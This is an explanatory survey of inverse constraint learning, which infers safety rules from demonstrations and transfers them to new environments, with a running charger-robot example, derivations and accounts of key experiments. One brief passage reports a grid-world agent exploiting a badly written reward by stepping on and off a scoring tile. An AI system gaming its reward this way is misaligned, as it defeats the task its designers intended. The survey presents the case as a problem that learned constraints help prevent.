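# Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations and transferring them to new environments

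## What it means to infer a safety constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a safety rule from recordings of a person or trained system that already follows it. The evidence is what the demonstrator avoids. If a competent demonstrator could have done the task faster or scored higher another way, but never did, that way is probably off limits. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar aim, which is to learn a constraint that rules out high-scoring behaviour the demonstrator could have chosen but didn't.

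These methods exist because people rarely write safety rules down in full. People don't tell a friend who is making toast not to break the plates, and they may forget to tell a kitchen robot too. Other rules are hard to put into numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a motorway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather.

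*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this inference with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the shorter one. The training simulator has no lion, so a robot trained there on reward alone would take the shorter bridge and meet the lion in the real world. A robot that has also seen a demonstrator take the longer bridge can infer that it should avoid the shorter one, without knowing why.

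### Rewards, costs and limits

Most of the literature models a task as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some state, such as a robot's position and speed, and the agent takes an action. The dynamics describe how actions change the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run. The task reward scores how well a run does the job and contains no term for safety. A separate cost measures how unsafe a state or action is.

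A constrained Markov decision process puts these pieces together. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the task reward, $c$ is the cost, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on the cost. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs of the policy $\pi$. An engineer who knows $r$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ can search for $\pi$. In inverse constraint learning, the reward is known and the demonstrations are samples of a good $\pi$, but $c$ is unknown.

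A constraint is soft if its limit is above zero. As Liu and colleagues point out, the agent may then enter even a state with a very high cost, if it does so rarely enough to keep the average under $\epsilon$. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent may never incur a positive cost. A hard constraint therefore amounts to a set of forbidden states and actions, which is how Anwar and colleagues treat it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a different cost convention and write the same requirement as $c(s_t,a_t)\le 0$ with probability 1 at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also covers an intermediate case, in which the total cost of each run must stay under a limit that may be above zero.

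### Three routes to a charger

The running example is a robot that has to reach its charger by one of three routes. Route A takes 4 steps and crosses a wet cell, w. Route B takes 6 steps. Route C takes 8 steps and crosses a cell v. The task reward is −1 per step, so the routes score −4, −6 and −8. Every demonstration follows route B.

If only the number of steps mattered, the demonstrator would have taken A and saved two steps. Something on A must rule it out, and the wet cell is the obvious candidate. The demonstrations give no comparable evidence about C, because a demonstrator trying to minimize steps would avoid C whether or not v is dangerous.

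The kind of limit affects which demonstrations to expect. Suppose that crossing w has a safety cost of 1 and that there is no discounting. Under a soft limit of 0.1, the best policy takes A in one run out of ten and B in the other nine, for an average of 5.8 steps. Under a limit of zero, it takes B every time. Demonstrations that never take A therefore fit a hard constraint better, although the difference would be difficult to see with only a few runs.

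The inference also requires a demonstrator who is trying to do well. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes this precise by allowing a demonstration's cost to be up to $(1+\delta)$ times that of the best safe trajectory. With $\delta=0.4$, the demonstrator would take at most 5.6 steps if A were safe, so choosing the six-step route B still proves that A is unsafe. With $\delta=0.5$, the limit rises to 6 steps. The demonstrator could then choose B even if the whole floor were safe, so the demonstrations no longer prove anything about w.

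A better route that the demonstrator didn't take suggests a constraint only if the demonstrator could have taken it. Chou and colleagues count only better trajectories that obey the known dynamics and control limits and that start and finish in the right places. Physical limits, rather than a rule, may still prevent the remaining trajectories. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use "constraint" for both a speed limit of 100 km/h and an engine too weak to accelerate at more than 4 m/s². A record of normal driving looks the same in either case, so a learned constraint may mix what the demonstrator must not do with what the vehicle cannot do.

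### How this differs from copying and from inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. For the charger it would reproduce route B, which may be enough for a robot that always starts from the same spot. Problems begin when the robot drifts off the route, because the training data, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, leave out the unfamiliar states that the policy's own errors lead to. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some control tasks the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the demonstrator's actions are easy to learn on the recorded states. This is not true of every task, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent theory with guarantees that do not worsen as the task gets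 longer.

Even a perfect copy of the demonstrations contains no separate statement of what the robot must avoid, and more recordings of the same task do not add one. If the charger moves, the copied actions still lead to the old location, and the policy does not mark w as a cell to avoid on the way to the new one. SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), is an intermediate approach. It estimates how safe states are, including states outside the demonstrations, and trains a policy accordingly, but it does not try to recover the constraint itself. The user gets a safer policy for the current task but no explicit rule to apply to another task.

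Inverse reinforcement learning goes further than copying and infers a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this search for the reward of a problem without constraints with constraint inference, which assumes that the reward is available and looks for the constraints. Learning a whole reward is difficult because too many rewards fit the same demonstrations. As Scobee and Sastry recall, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any demonstration. In the charger example, a penalty of more than 2 on the wet cell explains why the demonstrator takes B, but a bonus of more than 2 on some cell that only B crosses explains it equally well, even though it has nothing to do with water.

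When both the reward and the constraint are unknown, even more combinations explain the same behaviour, so most methods fix the reward, although some later ones do not. Chou and colleagues give one reason for fixing it. If the constraint is only a penalty inside an unknown reward, one cannot tell whether a movement avoided the penalty or simply improved the score, and the result is hard to transfer to a task with a different score. Whether a penalty can replace a constraint is still disputed. Anwar and colleagues argue, more practically, that most instructions have the form "do this, while not doing that", and that the "do this" part is often easy to write as a simple reward. For example, it is easy to specify that a car should reach its destination quickly, but difficult to specify everything it must not do on the way.

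The assumption is riskier when nobody can write down the task reward, which may then have to be learned from other data. In one experiment, Scobee and Sastry first learned a distance-based reward from people who walked across an empty space. They then kept this reward fixed and looked for the constraint that would explain how 16 volunteers walked when there was an obstacle on the floor. An error in the learned reward would carry over into the inferred constraint, because the method attributes every detour that the reward doesn't explain to a constraint.

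### Four kinds of new environment

The main reason to infer a constraint is to reuse it in a new environment, which can differ from the original in several ways. Research on generalisation often groups these differences under the term "context". In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025), the context may be the positions of obstacles, the geometry of the layout or the parameters of the dynamics, while the task is specified separately as a reward. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the context can also determine the reward. For a learned constraint, it is better to treat these kinds of change separately, since the same constraint may hold under one and fail under another.

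| New environment | What changes | In the charger example |
|---|---|---|
| New task | The task reward | The robot has to fetch a parcel |
| New layout | Where things are | The puddle lies in a different cell |
| New agent body | The agent's own states and actions | A walking robot replaces one on wheels |
| New dynamics | The effect of an action | A polished floor makes the robot slide |

A new task is the mildest change. Kim and colleagues define a task by its reward and assume that the dynamics and the constraint stay the same across tasks. A correct hard constraint then carries over, so w stays forbidden whatever the robot has to fetch. An incomplete constraint may still fail. If the parcel lies beyond v, the best route to it runs through v, and the charger demonstrations gave no evidence about whether v is allowed.

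How well a constraint transfers to a new layout depends largely on how the learner expressed it. Scobee and Sastry distinguish constraints on a particular state, on an action, and on a feature, meaning a property that many states can share. The original demonstrations equally support the state constraint "never enter cell w" and the feature constraint "never enter a wet cell". If the puddle moves, the feature constraint still keeps the robot out of it, while the state constraint only makes the robot walk around a cell that is now dry.

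A new body raises a more basic difficulty, because the learned constraint may take inputs that the new agent does not have. Anwar and colleagues faced this problem when they moved a constraint from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state dimensions, to a much simpler robot called Point. The constraint could use only what the two robots had in common, so they relearned it from Ant's position coordinates alone. They also tried an Ant with two legs disabled. That case is partly a change of body and partly a change of dynamics, because in the model the damage mainly changes what the robot's actions achieve.

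A constraint that seems to depend only on location can fail when the dynamics change. On a polished floor the robot may slide into w from the cell beside it, so forbidding w alone no longer determines when it must start braking. Conversely, a demonstrator whose robot slides will also avoid the neighbouring cells, and the learner will mark these as forbidden even for a nimble robot that could use them safely. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the learner normally recovers the set of states from which the demonstrator's own system could no longer avoid harm, and that this set changes with the dynamics.

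### The basic loop

Many of the algorithms share one procedure. The learner starts with no safety constraint and finds the best policy for the task reward. It compares this policy's runs with the demonstrations and raises the cost of whatever occurs only in its own runs. It then finds the best policy under the new constraint and compares again, repeating these steps until its runs resemble the demonstrations.

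In the charger example, two rounds are enough. In the first, the learner takes A because nothing forbids it. Comparing the routes identifies the cells on A but not on B, and if the learner describes cells by whether they are wet, it singles out w. In the second, w is forbidden, so the best remaining route is B, which matches the demonstrations. The learner never takes C, so it has no reason to forbid v.

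Kim and colleagues describe the loop as a game between two players. The policy player looks for reward within the current constraint. The constraint player chooses the cost function that penalises the learner's policies most heavily relative to the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues set the cost limit at the demonstrator's cost, so the learner has to be at least as safe as the demonstrator but can behave differently. It may earn more reward if it finds a better route that is just as safe.

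Forbidding whatever only the learner does can easily rule out too much. Many training methods deliberately keep some randomness in the policy, so the learner will occasionally wander down C. The demonstrator never did, so the method forbids v too, and eventually every state the demonstrator did not visit. Scobee and Sastry show that this is always the best-fitting answer if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions. Such a constraint is over-conservative, meaning that it forbids safe states or actions. It may do little harm on the original task but leave no permitted route to the parcel when the task changes. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time and stop when a further one explains little. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that favours forbidding less, and Kim and colleagues collect demonstrations of several tasks.

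The loop also takes a lot of computation, because every round includes a planning or training problem. If the learner practises in the real environment, it may break the constraint before discovering it. Constrained inverse optimal control, a parallel line of work in control engineering, avoids the repeated training. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations that a locally best trajectory normally has to satisfy. Roughly, if a small change to the trajectory would improve the score, some constraint must rule out that change, and a safety constraint can do so only at points where the trajectory touches its boundary. Researchers insert the demonstrations into the equations and solve for the unknown constraint.

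According to Zhang and colleagues, methods of this kind need little data but usually require known dynamics and a constraint whose mathematical form is known in advance. The loop can handle unknown dynamics and neural network constraints, but it needs extra data, some of it possibly from unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' method learns an approximate model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations alone. It then uses the model to generate better-scoring variants of the demonstrated runs and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour, which no robot has to carry out.

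## The first algorithms, 2018 to 2021

The earliest algorithms assume that a shortcut the demonstrator doesn't use is probably unsafe. In 2018, Chou and colleagues used logic to infer constraints, reasoning that if the demonstrator always takes the best safe route, every better route must be unsafe. A year later, Scobee and Sastry took a probabilistic approach, comparing how likely the demonstrations are with and without a given constraint.

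### Every cheaper route must be unsafe

Control engineers usually score a task by a cost that the system should minimise, such as path length. This task cost is the negative of the task reward and is separate from the safety cost. Chou and colleagues start from one demonstration and consider all the lower-cost trajectories that the system could physically have taken between the same start and goal. If the demonstration is optimal, each of these trajectories must enter the unsafe region.

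The method samples the lower-cost trajectories because there are usually far too many to list. A trajectory is a long list of positions and controls, so it is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the lower-cost trajectories fill a region of that space. The sampling technique, called hit-and-run, starts at a point inside the region, picks a random direction, moves a random distance along that line without leaving the region, and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the region. With linear dynamics and a quadratic task cost, solving a quadratic equation gives the two points where each line meets the region's boundary. For more complicated systems, the algorithm has to find usable points on the line by trial and error, which is slower.

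The next step divides the space into $G$ cells and gives each cell $z$ a label $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, meaning an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, then looks for labels that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\in\xi}O(z)=0\ \text{ for every demonstration }\xi,\qquad \sum_{z\in\xi'}O(z)\ge 1\ \text{ for every cheaper trajectory }\xi'.$$

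Many labellings may satisfy these conditions. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, Chou and colleagues take each unvisited cell in turn, assume it is safe, and rerun the solver. If no solution remains, the cell must be unsafe.

In the charger example, suppose that route A crosses three cells on the way to the charger and route B crosses none of them. The program requires only that at least one of the three is unsafe. Seven labellings of those cells remain, and none of the cells is unsafe in all seven. If demonstrations of other tasks have crossed the two dry cells, those two must be safe, so w is guaranteed unsafe. Route C is longer than B, so it is never among the shorter trajectories, and the solver can label v safe or unsafe.

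A long shortcut is weak evidence because any of its cells may be the unsafe one. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample shortcuts that change only a short stretch of the safe demonstration. If only one point differs, the cell at that point must be unsafe.

The same reasoning limits what the method can prove. To prove that a state is unsafe, it must know that all the other states on the shortcut are safe, so the unsafe state must be one step from a safe state. Chou and colleagues prove that the guaranteed-unsafe states lie in an outer shell of the unsafe region, no thicker than the longest step the system can take. Knowing the complete shell would be enough to keep the same robot out, because the robot could not cross it in one step. But in their experiments, the method often identified only part of the shell. Along a long straight wall, for example, no shorter path enters the wall at only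 one point, so the method cannot use the task cost to identify a particular cell there as unsafe.

In one small example, a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduces them to three. More demonstrations can't distinguish between the last three, because no task has a lower-cost trajectory that passes through only one of the two cells still in doubt.

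One way to choose among the remaining sets is to add a preference, such as for neighbouring cells to have the same label. In the experiments this brought the learned set closer to the true one, but the result is no longer guaranteed. Even the guaranteed set can include safe cells if the algorithm checks a continuous movement at too few moments, because it may miss the cell where the violation occurred. This happened beside the obstacle in a test with a simulated car.

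Chou and colleagues also tested people steering a car in a driving simulator. Because these people could not be expected to drive optimally, the algorithm treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its task cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. As the cost rose from 90% to 100%, the assumed probability that the route was unsafe fell from 1 to 0. This experiment had the highest error of any they ran. The algorithm did much better on hilly ground, where it received the steepness of the ground as a feature and recovered the exact slope limit, 0.05, from a single safe path. Steepness is one number, so the grid needed only a few dozen cells. A grid with ten cells per dimension has a million cells in six dimensions, and Chou and colleagues call this poor scaling the method's largest shortcoming.

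### Demonstrations that are only locally best

The 2018 method also expects a demonstrator who finds the best route overall, or comes within a known margin of it. People often settle for a route that no small adjustment would improve, even if a quite different one would be better. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, handle such demonstrations with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. They describe the unsafe region by a few unknown numbers $\theta$, such as the edges of a box, instead of by a grid. If $J(\xi)$ is the task cost of a trajectory and $g(\xi,\theta)\le 0$ means that it is safe, the conditions are

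$$g(\xi,\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,g(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad \nabla J(\xi)+\lambda\,\nabla g(\xi,\theta)=0 .$$

Known constraints, including the dynamics, add similar terms. The first condition requires the demonstration to be safe. The number $\lambda$, called a multiplier, measures how strongly the constraint limits improvements in the task cost. It can't be negative, and the third condition makes it zero unless the demonstration touches the constraint boundary. The last condition requires the constraint's gradient, multiplied by $\lambda$, to cancel the gradient of the task cost, so that no small safe change to the demonstration lowers the cost.

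Suppose a robot moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through one intermediate point (1, $y$) and can choose only $y$. Its task cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two moves, $2(1+y^2)$. An obstacle of unknown height $\theta$ stands in the middle, so the robot is safe if $\theta-y\le 0$. If $\lambda$ is the multiplier on this constraint, an optimal demonstration satisfies the stationarity condition $4y-\lambda=0$. If the demonstrator chooses $y=1$, then $\lambda=4$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, the robot must be touching the obstacle, so the obstacle's height is exactly 1. If the demonstrator goes straight, with $y=0$, then $\lambda=0$, and the demonstration shows only that the obstacle doesn't rise above 0.

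With several boxes, Chou and colleagues also have to determine which face of each box the trajectory is avoiding. They encode these choices as binary variables and solve for everything together. They can then test any state by requiring it to be safe, then unsafe, and checking each time whether a solution exists. The state is guaranteed unsafe if no solution allows it to be safe, guaranteed safe if no solution allows it to be unsafe, and otherwise undecided. For a new task, a planner can use only the guaranteed-safe states. The guarantees hold if the true constraint has the assumed form and the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal. For imperfect demonstrations, the method minimises the violation of the optimality conditions, and the proof no longer applies.

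In principle, locally optimal demonstrations can never reveal more of the unsafe region than globally optimal ones. An infinitely thin wall at the bend in a path would block every small improvement, so the local conditions can't be used to infer a solid box behind it. If the path is known to be globally optimal, distant shortcuts are also evidence. But in practice, sampling finds only some of those shortcuts, and the new method learned more in the harder tests.

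In one of these tests, a robot arm with seven joints served drinks. From five imperfect human demonstrations in virtual reality, the method had to recover 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar and cabinet, the permitted tilt of the hand and the space to leave around a customer. The main calculation took 17.2 seconds, and the method recovered the full safe and unsafe sets. An earlier method based on sampling did not learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. For a simulated quadrotor flying between buildings, the method had to infer constraints with 23 unknown parameters from six computer-generated demonstrations. The solver found no solution with one box-shaped building, so the method added a second.

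The approach can also handle some uncertainty about the task cost, but how much it can infer depends on the range of possible costs. In one test, Chou and colleagues let two weights in the task cost be negative. The demonstrator might then have wanted a long path, which would explain the detours without any obstacle, so the method could not guarantee that any state was safe or unsafe. When 20 weights were unknown but all positive, it recovered the obstacle completely.

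This method needs the equations of the dynamics, while the 2018 method needs only a simulator. Later work has kept the same conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the whole set of constraints that fit the demonstrations, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) again starts from locally optimal trajectories and their multipliers.

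### Scoring constraints by likelihood

Logic can leave several constraints standing without any reason to prefer one of them. Scobee and Sastry rank the candidates by assuming that the demonstrator usually picks good trajectories but sometimes picks worse ones. In their model, which they take from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ is

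$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{\beta R(\xi')} .$$

The sum runs over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers high rewards. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best trajectory. The examples below use $\beta=1$ unless otherwise noted.

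Now suppose that a constraint forbids something that no demonstration contains. It removes a set of trajectories whose total probability was $p$. Those trajectories contributed $pZ$ to the sum, so the new sum is $(1-p)Z$, while the numerator for each demonstration stays the same. The probability of each demonstration therefore rises to

$$P'(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{(1-p)Z}=\frac{P(\xi)}{1-p}.$$

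A constraint that removes probability $p$ and is consistent with all $n$ independent demonstrations multiplies their joint likelihood by $(1-p)^{-n}$. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding a demonstration. If even one demonstration violates a constraint, that constraint has zero likelihood, so a single careless run through the wet cell $w$ would rule out a constraint against entering it.

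The three routes to the charger have rewards of −4, −6 and −8, which gives these probabilities:

| Route | Nothing forbidden | w forbidden | w and v forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.867 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.117 | 0.881 | 1 |
| C | 0.016 | 0.119 | 0 |

Forbidding w removes 0.867 of the probability and makes each demonstration of B about 7.5 times as likely. Forbidding v as well removes 0.119 of what remains and multiplies the likelihood of each demonstration by only a further 1.14. The likelihood therefore clearly distinguishes the two cells, but it still rises when v is forbidden.

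Since forbidding everything unvisited always gives the highest likelihood, Scobee and Sastry build up the constraint greedily. Each candidate forbids one state, one action or one feature. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate, for each candidate, the share of expected trajectories that would contain the state, action or feature at least once.
2. Discard the candidates that any demonstration violates, and select the one with the largest share.
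3. Check how much the selected candidate improves the fit. If the improvement is above a threshold, add the candidate and start again with the new constraint in place. Otherwise, stop without adding it.

Greedy selection may miss a better combination of constraints, but after $i$ rounds the chosen constraints remove at least $1-((i-1)/i)^i$ times as much probability as the best set of $i$ candidates would. This bound is 75% after two rounds and never falls below about 63%.

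The stopping rule measures the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of trajectories in the demonstrations and the one the model predicts. The divergence is zero if the two match. The likelihood would be a poor guide because it depends on the number of demonstrations. Forbidding v raises the joint likelihood 3.6-fold with ten runs along B and over 300,000-fold with 100, although the routes in the data are the same.

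Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 in their main experiments. If every charger demonstration follows B, the divergence falls by 2.02 when w is forbidden and by another 0.127 when v is forbidden. The algorithm would therefore forbid both cells at a threshold of 0.1, but only w at 0.2. If the noise parameter is instead set to $\beta=2$, the model predicts far fewer visits to C, the second drop is only 0.018, and the algorithm forbids only w at either threshold. The engineer's choice of threshold and noise parameter can therefore determine whether v remains available for a later task.

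The first experiment used a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent could move in eight directions and had to take a short path from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly selected constraints on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. More demonstrations reduced the number of false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned constraints matched the data closely, but many were wrong.

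In the experiment with 16 volunteers, the algorithm worked on a grid of one-foot cells and correctly found an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It missed some of the obstacle's cells because the cells it had already marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but might also have marked more cells outside it.

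### When actions have uncertain results

The formula for $P(\xi)$ is exact only if each action has one possible result. On a slippery floor, the reward of a run depends partly on luck, which the demonstrator can't control. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) solves this by assigning probabilities to individual actions rather than whole runs. In this version, called maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator favours actions with a high expected future reward, given only what has happened so far.

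If any movement might end in a slip, a rule that the robot must never enter w could forbid every route. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which set a limit $\psi(x)$ for each state $x$ on the probability that the next action leads into it. A limit of 0 forbids any risk, and a limit of 1 removes the constraint. The algorithm infers the lowest limit that still permits all the demonstrated actions, as long as this does not leave the agent with no permitted action. If the demonstrator sometimes walks beside the puddle, where the chance of slipping into w is 5%, the limit for w can't be below 5%.

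The ranking of candidates works much as before. Let $V_C$ be the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated rewards that an agent under constraint $C$ can expect from the start, calculated backwards one step at a time. For a larger constraint $C'$, the ratio

$$F=e^{V_{C'}-V_C}$$

takes the place of $1-p$, and equals it if nothing is random. Each demonstration becomes $1/F$ times as likely, so the algorithm adds the candidate with the smallest $F$. McPherson and colleagues show how to calculate $F$ in the same backward pass as the values themselves, so the computation grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as in the version without randomness.

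They tested the algorithm with 100 demonstrations on a simulated grid, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. They report that it recovered the true constraints by the fifth round. For its sixth choice, it wrongly picked a harmless cell on the edge of the area the demonstrator had visited, and it did not find the constraints further away. All the state constraints in this test had the same risk limit, 25%, so the test did not show whether the method can tell apart dangers that the demonstrator treats differently.

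Both versions need a finite table of states and actions. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) generates such a table for systems that move continuously and recovers constraints on simulated pendulums with two and four state dimensions. The demonstrators did not have to be optimal or cover much of the state space. Anwar and colleagues keep the maximum likelihood objective but replace the table with a neural network.

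### A distribution instead of a single answer

The greedy algorithm returns one set of constraints, which gives no sign that the case against w is much stronger than the case against v. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a probability distribution over constraints instead. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a constraint set $C$ after the demonstrations $D$:

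$$P(C\mid D)\propto P(D\mid C)\,P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is its probability before anyone has seen a demonstration.

For the charger, suppose that w and v each start with an independent 50% chance of being forbidden, and that the demonstrator follows the probability model above. After one run along B, the probability of being forbidden is 89% for w and 53% for v. After five runs, it is above 99.9% for w but only 65% for v, and after 20 runs it is 93% for v. The probability for v rises because a demonstrator who was allowed to use C would take it in about one run in eight. With $\beta=2$, visits to C would be much rarer, and five runs along B would leave v at 52%.

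These probabilities are useful when the robot gets a new task. If the parcel lies beyond v, the robot can avoid v as a precaution or ask for a demonstration that would show whether it needs to. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose using the probabilities to train cautious policies and to choose which demonstrations to request. They also list practical advantages over earlier algorithms, including that their method accepts partial trajectories, and even separate state-action pairs, and can handle random environments and imperfect demonstrators. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than with earlier methods.

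An environment with 100 states has $2^{100}$ possible constraint sets, too many to list. According to Liu and colleagues, the method instead draws samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and spends more time on the probable ones. Each candidate combines a set of forbidden states with a penalty for entering them. To reduce the computation, Papadimitriou and colleagues also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints in parts of the environment and then combines them. The Berkeley thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* presents a later Bayesian method that avoids calculating a new policy at every iteration. The user ranks groups of demonstrations, and the method uses the ranking to infer the constraints and how serious different violations are.

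## Neural constraints and the first transfer tests, 2021 to 2023

Scobee and Sastry's list of candidate constraints works on a small grid but not on a robot like Ant, whose state has 113 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into only ten cells would produce $10^{113}$ cells in total. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained a neural network that can evaluate any combination of state and action, including those not seen in training. Because the network is separate from the policy, an engineer can also use it with a different robot and task, which several research groups tested between 2021 and 2023.

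### A network in place of the list

The network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each state and action. A score near 1 means allowed and a score near 0 means forbidden. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps,

$$\zeta_\theta(\xi)=\prod_{t}\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t),$$

so one forbidden step is enough to rule out the whole trajectory. Small doubts also add up. A run of 500 steps that each score 0.99 has a total score below 0.01.

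Anwar and colleagues put this score into Scobee and Sastry's probability model, where it replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory breaks a constraint. With $n$ demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, the training objective is the average log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\beta R(\xi_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\big]-\log\int e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,\zeta_\theta(\xi)\,d\xi .$$

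The first part is highest when the network allows everything in the demonstrations. The integral is the continuous version of the sum $Z$, and it shrinks when the network forbids trajectories with a high reward. Nobody can calculate it directly for a robot, but training needs only the gradient, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

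Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that the model predicts under the current constraint, and a sample of its runs gives an estimate of the second term. Each update raises the scores of the demonstrator's behavior and lowers the scores of the learner's, and the terms cancel where the demonstrator and learner behave alike.

In the charger example with $\beta=1$, the learner starts by taking route A with probability 0.867 and route C with probability 0.016. The first update therefore pushes the score of w down about 55 times as hard as the score of v. After w is forbidden, updates continue to push the score of v down because the learner still sometimes takes C.

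Anwar and colleagues discourage unnecessary prohibitions by adding the term $\delta\sum_{\xi}[\zeta_\theta(\xi)-1]$ to the objective, where $\xi$ ranges over the demonstrations and the learner's own runs. The term is zero if the network allows everything and negative otherwise. In their two-bridge world, the network forbade fewer states when $\delta$ was larger, and none when $\delta=1$.

A short calculation suggests that the term slows over-conservative learning more than it prevents it. Suppose v has its own adjustable score $q$ and the extra term is averaged over the learner's runs, as the gradient is. The likelihood then pushes $q$ down in proportion to $1/q$, while the extra term pushes it up in proportion to $\delta$. Since $q$ is at most 1 and $\delta$ is below 1, the downward push is always larger. In practice, training ends after a limited number of updates and nearby states share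 network weights, so v may still avoid being learned as a constraint.

In each round of training, the policy maximises reward while it keeps the expected value of $1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)$ below a small limit, typically 0.01. A limit of exactly zero would leave no permitted policy, because the network never outputs a perfect 1. To save time, the algorithm updates the constraint several times before it trains the policy again. The sampled runs then come from a policy that is slightly out of date, with older weights $\bar\theta$, and importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run the weight

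$$\frac{\zeta_\theta(\xi)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(\xi)} .$$

If the network has halved its score for a route since the learner last practised, runs along that route count half as much. In the two-bridge world, training with repeated updates converged faster than with single updates when these weights were used, but failed or gave a low reward without them. The correction becomes unreliable if the constraint changes too much between policies, so Anwar and colleagues also derived bounds on how far the old and new policies can differ and set maximum values for those bounds.

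The same method can stop an agent from exploiting a badly written task reward. In one grid world, an agent is meant to sail clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it enters a marked tile. With this reward alone, it steps on and off one marked tile repeatedly. After learning from demonstrations of complete laps, it rarely tries to go anticlockwise.

### Giving Ant's constraint to other robots

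For the transfer test, Anwar and colleagues trained the constraint network on Ant with 45 demonstration runs of 500 steps each. The task reward increased with distance covered in any direction, but the robot was not allowed to go below −3 on one axis. They then held the network fixed and trained policies for two new agents.

The first, Point, earned its reward by moving in a circle with a radius of 10 around its starting position. About 40% of that circle lies beyond the forbidden line, so the reward encouraged Point to cross it. The second was the Ant with the motors in two of its legs disabled. Its reward was the same as before, but it had to learn a new way of walking.

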